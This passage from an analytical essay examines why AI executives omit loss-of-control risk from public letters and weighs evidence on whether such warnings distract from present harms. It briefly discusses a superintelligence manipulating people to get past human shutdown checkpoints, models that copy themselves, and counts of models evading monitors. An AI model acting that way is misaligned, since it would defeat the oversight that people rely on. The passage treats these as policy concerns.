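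Leaders also choose the genre they write in. In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, Austin (2026), Meta's former vice president of civil rights, wrote that the essay at first seemed a "refreshing take" amid the pessimism of other AI executives. Optimism can attract readers, some of whom will be customers.

### Customers and investors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI companies' economic incentives hinder transparency, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Saeri and colleagues write that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, for instance to keep a competitive advantage. Both observations are general and do not explain why any particular letter leaves out the risk.

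Companies respond quickly to harms that customers can see. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images in February 2024, Pichai called the results "unacceptable" and Google took the feature offline. The gap between discrimination and misalignment in the MIT figures fits this pattern. It is reasonable to infer that large consumer companies such as Alphabet and Meta talk about risks their customers already complain about, which so far rarely include losing control of a superintelligence.

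Anthropic, the main counterexample, named existential risk in its prospectus and still earns billions of dollars a quarter, so naming the danger has not obviously driven buyers away. But Anthropic sells heavily to businesses, and a bank, for example, expects its suppliers to list risks. Meta wants ordinary people to trust an agent with their health and finances, and a warning about extinction might put them off more than it would business customers.

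### Legal exposure

The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, over claims that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. A plaintiff could quote a chief executive's warning as evidence that the company knew its product was dangerous. Kayser-Bril recounts in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) that in other litigation in March 2026, over allegedly addictive products, experts from Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against them was too weak. Meta's defense in court is only weak evidence of how it edits essays.

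There is better evidence that companies restrict what their staff say. Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly to criticise the company freely. However, these cases concern employees, and chief executives are free to write what they like.

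A company would gain little legal protection by deleting a warning from a letter if its safety framework already contained the same admission. Securities law pushed Anthropic towards naming the risk. Legal caution therefore probably explains guarded wording, such as "could pose", better than it explains leaving the risk out.

### Competition

Zuckerberg wrote in an essay that slowing American releases by even a month could let "foreign models race ahead", Axios reported. Someone who believes this has a reason not to dwell on a danger that would justify slowing down. This is only a possible motive, and he did discuss the danger in that essay.

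Competition is a better explanation for why companies that name the risk promise so little than for why the risk is left out. Altman gives rivals no advantage by writing "extinction", but he might give them six weeks by delaying a training run. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive had all expressed support for being able to slow or pause development. The Future of Life Institute found that every such call was conditional on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that each could verify. Nobody had said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is an exception, because it acted before its rivals had agreed to do the same.

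### The political climate in the United States

AI companies have good reason to avoid quarrelling with Washington. In June 2026, within days of Anthropic releasing its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The Pentagon had also banned Anthropic's technology after a disagreement over AI safety, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Yet Anthropic has continued to issue the loudest warnings despite these disputes. The order also suggests that officials will sometimes treat a model as dangerous, so a company's own warnings would not necessarily offend them.

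The timing does not fit well either, because OpenAI largely stopped using the word "existential" after May 2023, about 20 months before Donald Trump returned to office. Pichai's Paris speech and Zuckerberg's first letter do date from the first year of Trump's second term, but neither man signed the 2023 extinction statement, so they were not withdrawing an earlier warning.

Bareis and colleagues argue that political influence has worked in the opposite direction. In their account, Elon Musk's alliance with Trump, and Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, helped to move existential risk to the centre of US policymaking. Musk is a plausible example because he has a long record of warnings, but Andreessen is a weak one because they themselves call him an accelerationist, someone who wants technology to advance faster.

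### Why an omission could matter

The public and legislators depend on developers for much of what they know about advanced AI, because developers run tests that outsiders cannot repeat and see their models months before anyone else. If developers leave a risk out, others will find it harder to weigh. David Krueger, a reviewer for the *AI Safety Index*, complained that chief executives are not telling people "how unprepared they are".

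Suppose a legislator must choose between funding 40 inspectors of AI laboratories and funding a program to help small firms adopt AI. If she has heard only Pichai's remark about missing out, the inspectors look like a waste. She might decide differently if she knew that since 2024 Google DeepMind's own framework has included a threshold for models that acquire resources and copy themselves.

An omission is most misleading when the company has already named the risk in another document, as Google had. *The Gentle Singularity* is a similar case, because OpenAI's safety page from the same year discusses AI that might undermine human control. Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter is a different case, because Meta's framework at the time also left out loss of control.

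People who think humanity can stop a dangerous AI also have reason to want companies to mention the danger. Swoboda and colleagues examine what they call the checkpoints argument, that humans will have several opportunities to intervene. They can refuse to build a superintelligence, avoid automating the whole economy, keep the system away from weapons, or switch it off. Steven Pinker's version is "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a superintelligence could manipulate people and find resources without their help. If they are right, people would have to intervene before a superintelligence exists, and to do that they need to know about the danger.

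A single letter may still make little difference, because legislators have advisers, testimony from researchers, and the companies' frameworks if they look for them. But company leaders' words do sometimes reach governments. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated to the European Parliament a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed months earlier.

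### AlgorithmWatch's case against the warnings

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, thinks such influence does harm. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, its head of journalism, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers whose executives met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953. Those executives decided to call for more research rather than fight the science directly, which delayed regulation. He argues that AI companies distract regulators in a new way, by warning that their products might one day end civilisation. In his view, these warnings make existing harms look small and make the companies seem the only people able to control what they have built.

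Kayser-Bril relies mainly on timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. The two open letters of 2023 appeared while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Musk and other executives signed the first, which called for a pause, but none of them paused. In her September speech, von der Leyen followed the extinction warning with praise for voluntary rules in the United States. A few months later, by Kayser-Bril's account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

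He does not claim to know of any plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the message worked. His conclusion about motive is therefore an inference, and other evidence does not fit it well. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google declined to sign the letter calling for a pause. If talking about existential risk was so useful, it is odd that OpenAI largely stopped using the term and that Meta never adopted it. He notes that the nuclear industry always minimised its catastrophic risks, but this could equally mean that admitting such risks usually harms a company more than it helps.

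The developers' official documents seldom mention misalignment, which also does not fit the picture of an industry flooding the debate with distant risks. However, the MIT study left out most speeches and all unlisted developers, so it may have missed the statements that worry Kayser-Bril.

The best support for his argument is OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, which he does not discuss. It reserved strong government action for superintelligence. A company that wanted to postpone regulation would take that position, but so would one that sincerely thought the serious danger lay in the future.

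AlgorithmWatch's fuller statement, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, is more moderate. In it, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. They object to expected-value calculations in which extinction outweighs everything else. For example, a policy with a 1% chance of saving a future population of one trillion has an expected benefit of 10 billion lives, more than everyone now alive. By this reasoning, no present injustice could matter as much, even though the 1% is an expert's guess and the trillion is speculation.

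This is a good objection to ranking policies by such sums alone, but not to mentioning the risk. A company can say that it might lose control of its AI without claiming that nothing else matters. Loi and colleagues also criticise people who treat superintelligence as inevitable, and that criticism applies at least as strongly to a founder who announces that superintelligence is "now in sight" and leaves out the danger.

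They also argue that existential risk is convenient for business, because companies would lose their profits only if AI escaped control, when profits would no longer matter. They overlook the period before anyone knows whether that will happen, when governments that take the warning seriously may impose costs on companies by ordering tests, blocking releases or delaying training.

### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

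Even a sincere warning could draw attention away from people whom AI is harming now, so the distraction claim does not depend on anyone's motives. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made the claim forcefully, concluding that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial).

Swoboda and colleagues used newspaper articles and blog posts to reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. In their version, the talk distracts people through four effects. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether the talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

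| Supposed effect | Their reply | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is the simpler explanation | Neither side measured the effect of the talk itself |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates | They do so in other industries as well, usually by playing risks down | The talk could still add to their influence |
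| Companies steer discussion towards the future | There is little evidence of this, and Google responded publicly to biased images | One company's response says little about the rest |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk in 2024 | He signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, a year later |

They concluded that the argument was largely unsupported, but they accepted that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to stop a superintelligence from pursuing its own aims, so a research team with one budget might have to choose between working on bias and working on control. Their conclusion is fair as long as "unsupported" is not taken to mean "false". One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so he is not a neutral judge, but readers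 can check the reasoning.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a few lines of text. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

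Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it raised their rating of AI's capability to cause them by 0.18 points. Every group in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

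In the second experiment, by contrast, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. When researchers test many hypotheses, some differences will appear by chance, and after a correction for this the result narrowly missed the usual 5% cut-off (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no significant difference.

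These results are good evidence against the idea that people can worry about only one kind of danger at a time. They are weaker evidence about politics, because participants can rate every risk highly, while a parliament has limited time. The participants also answered right after reading a few headlines, so the experiments cannot rule out an effect from years of coverage.

The findings give some support for naming the risk, since just five headlines changed how people judged it. It is not known whether a chief executive's letter would have the same effect. Readers might give the letter more weight than a headline because its author's company builds the technology, or less because the company also sells it.

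### Whether words predict conduct

Leaving out the risk would matter less if company leaders' words were unconnected to their companies' actions. The Future of Life Institute found that leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their stance on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" and advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their policy positions match what they say about safety.

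That finding is mainly about reassurance, and warnings could be more reliable. But the index's grades suggest that warnings are not enough by themselves, since xAI failed on existential safety despite Musk's warnings. The three companies that scored higher all have leaders who discuss extreme risks in public, at least sometimes. With only nine companies, this may be a coincidence. It may also be that leaders who care about the danger both talk about it and pay for safety research, without the talk causing the research.

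Specific limits may be more informative than general warnings, but companies abandon those too. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept some limits, and it gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model. But after a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, while maintaining that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

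Compulsory reporting may change conduct more than voluntary statements do. Saeri and colleagues cite a British rule that took effect in October 2013 and required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Those companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe.

The estimate compares the change in British companies' emissions with the change in the others'. If British companies had cut their emissions by 12% and the others by 4%, the estimated effect of the rule would be eight percentage points. The comparison used independently verified emissions from individual sites, such as power plants and steel mills, measured in the same way before and after 2013. It found no significant change in the British companies' gross margins, so the cuts do not seem to have been ruinous.

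Much of this information was already public, and that is the most relevant detail for AI. An EU register listed emissions by site, so readers who wanted a company's total had to trace each site to its owner and add up the figures. The new rule required companies to put their totals in their annual reports, where investors, customers and staff could easily find them. Moving known information to a more prominent place may therefore have changed what companies did. By analogy, a warning about loss of control could have a different effect in the chief executive's letter than on page 30 of a safety framework.

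The analogy has serious limits. Carbon dioxide is measured in tonnes, which are the same at every company and can be checked by inspectors, but the risk of losing control of AI has no comparable unit. A company could therefore comply with a reporting rule by printing a standard paragraph every year. Companies can also improve their reported figures by shifting emissions elsewhere. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* points out that the British rule did not cover emissions in companies' supply chains. Similarly, an AI developer that had to report only on released models could keep its most dangerous model for internal use.

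The British evidence also comes from a legal duty to publish a figure, so it supports compulsory, comparable reporting much more than it supports adding a sentence about extinction to an essay. A closer equivalent for AI would be an audited count, in each annual report, of how often a developer's models had evaded its monitors, including models used only internally. Readers could compare the count with the previous year's and ask the chief executive to explain any increase.
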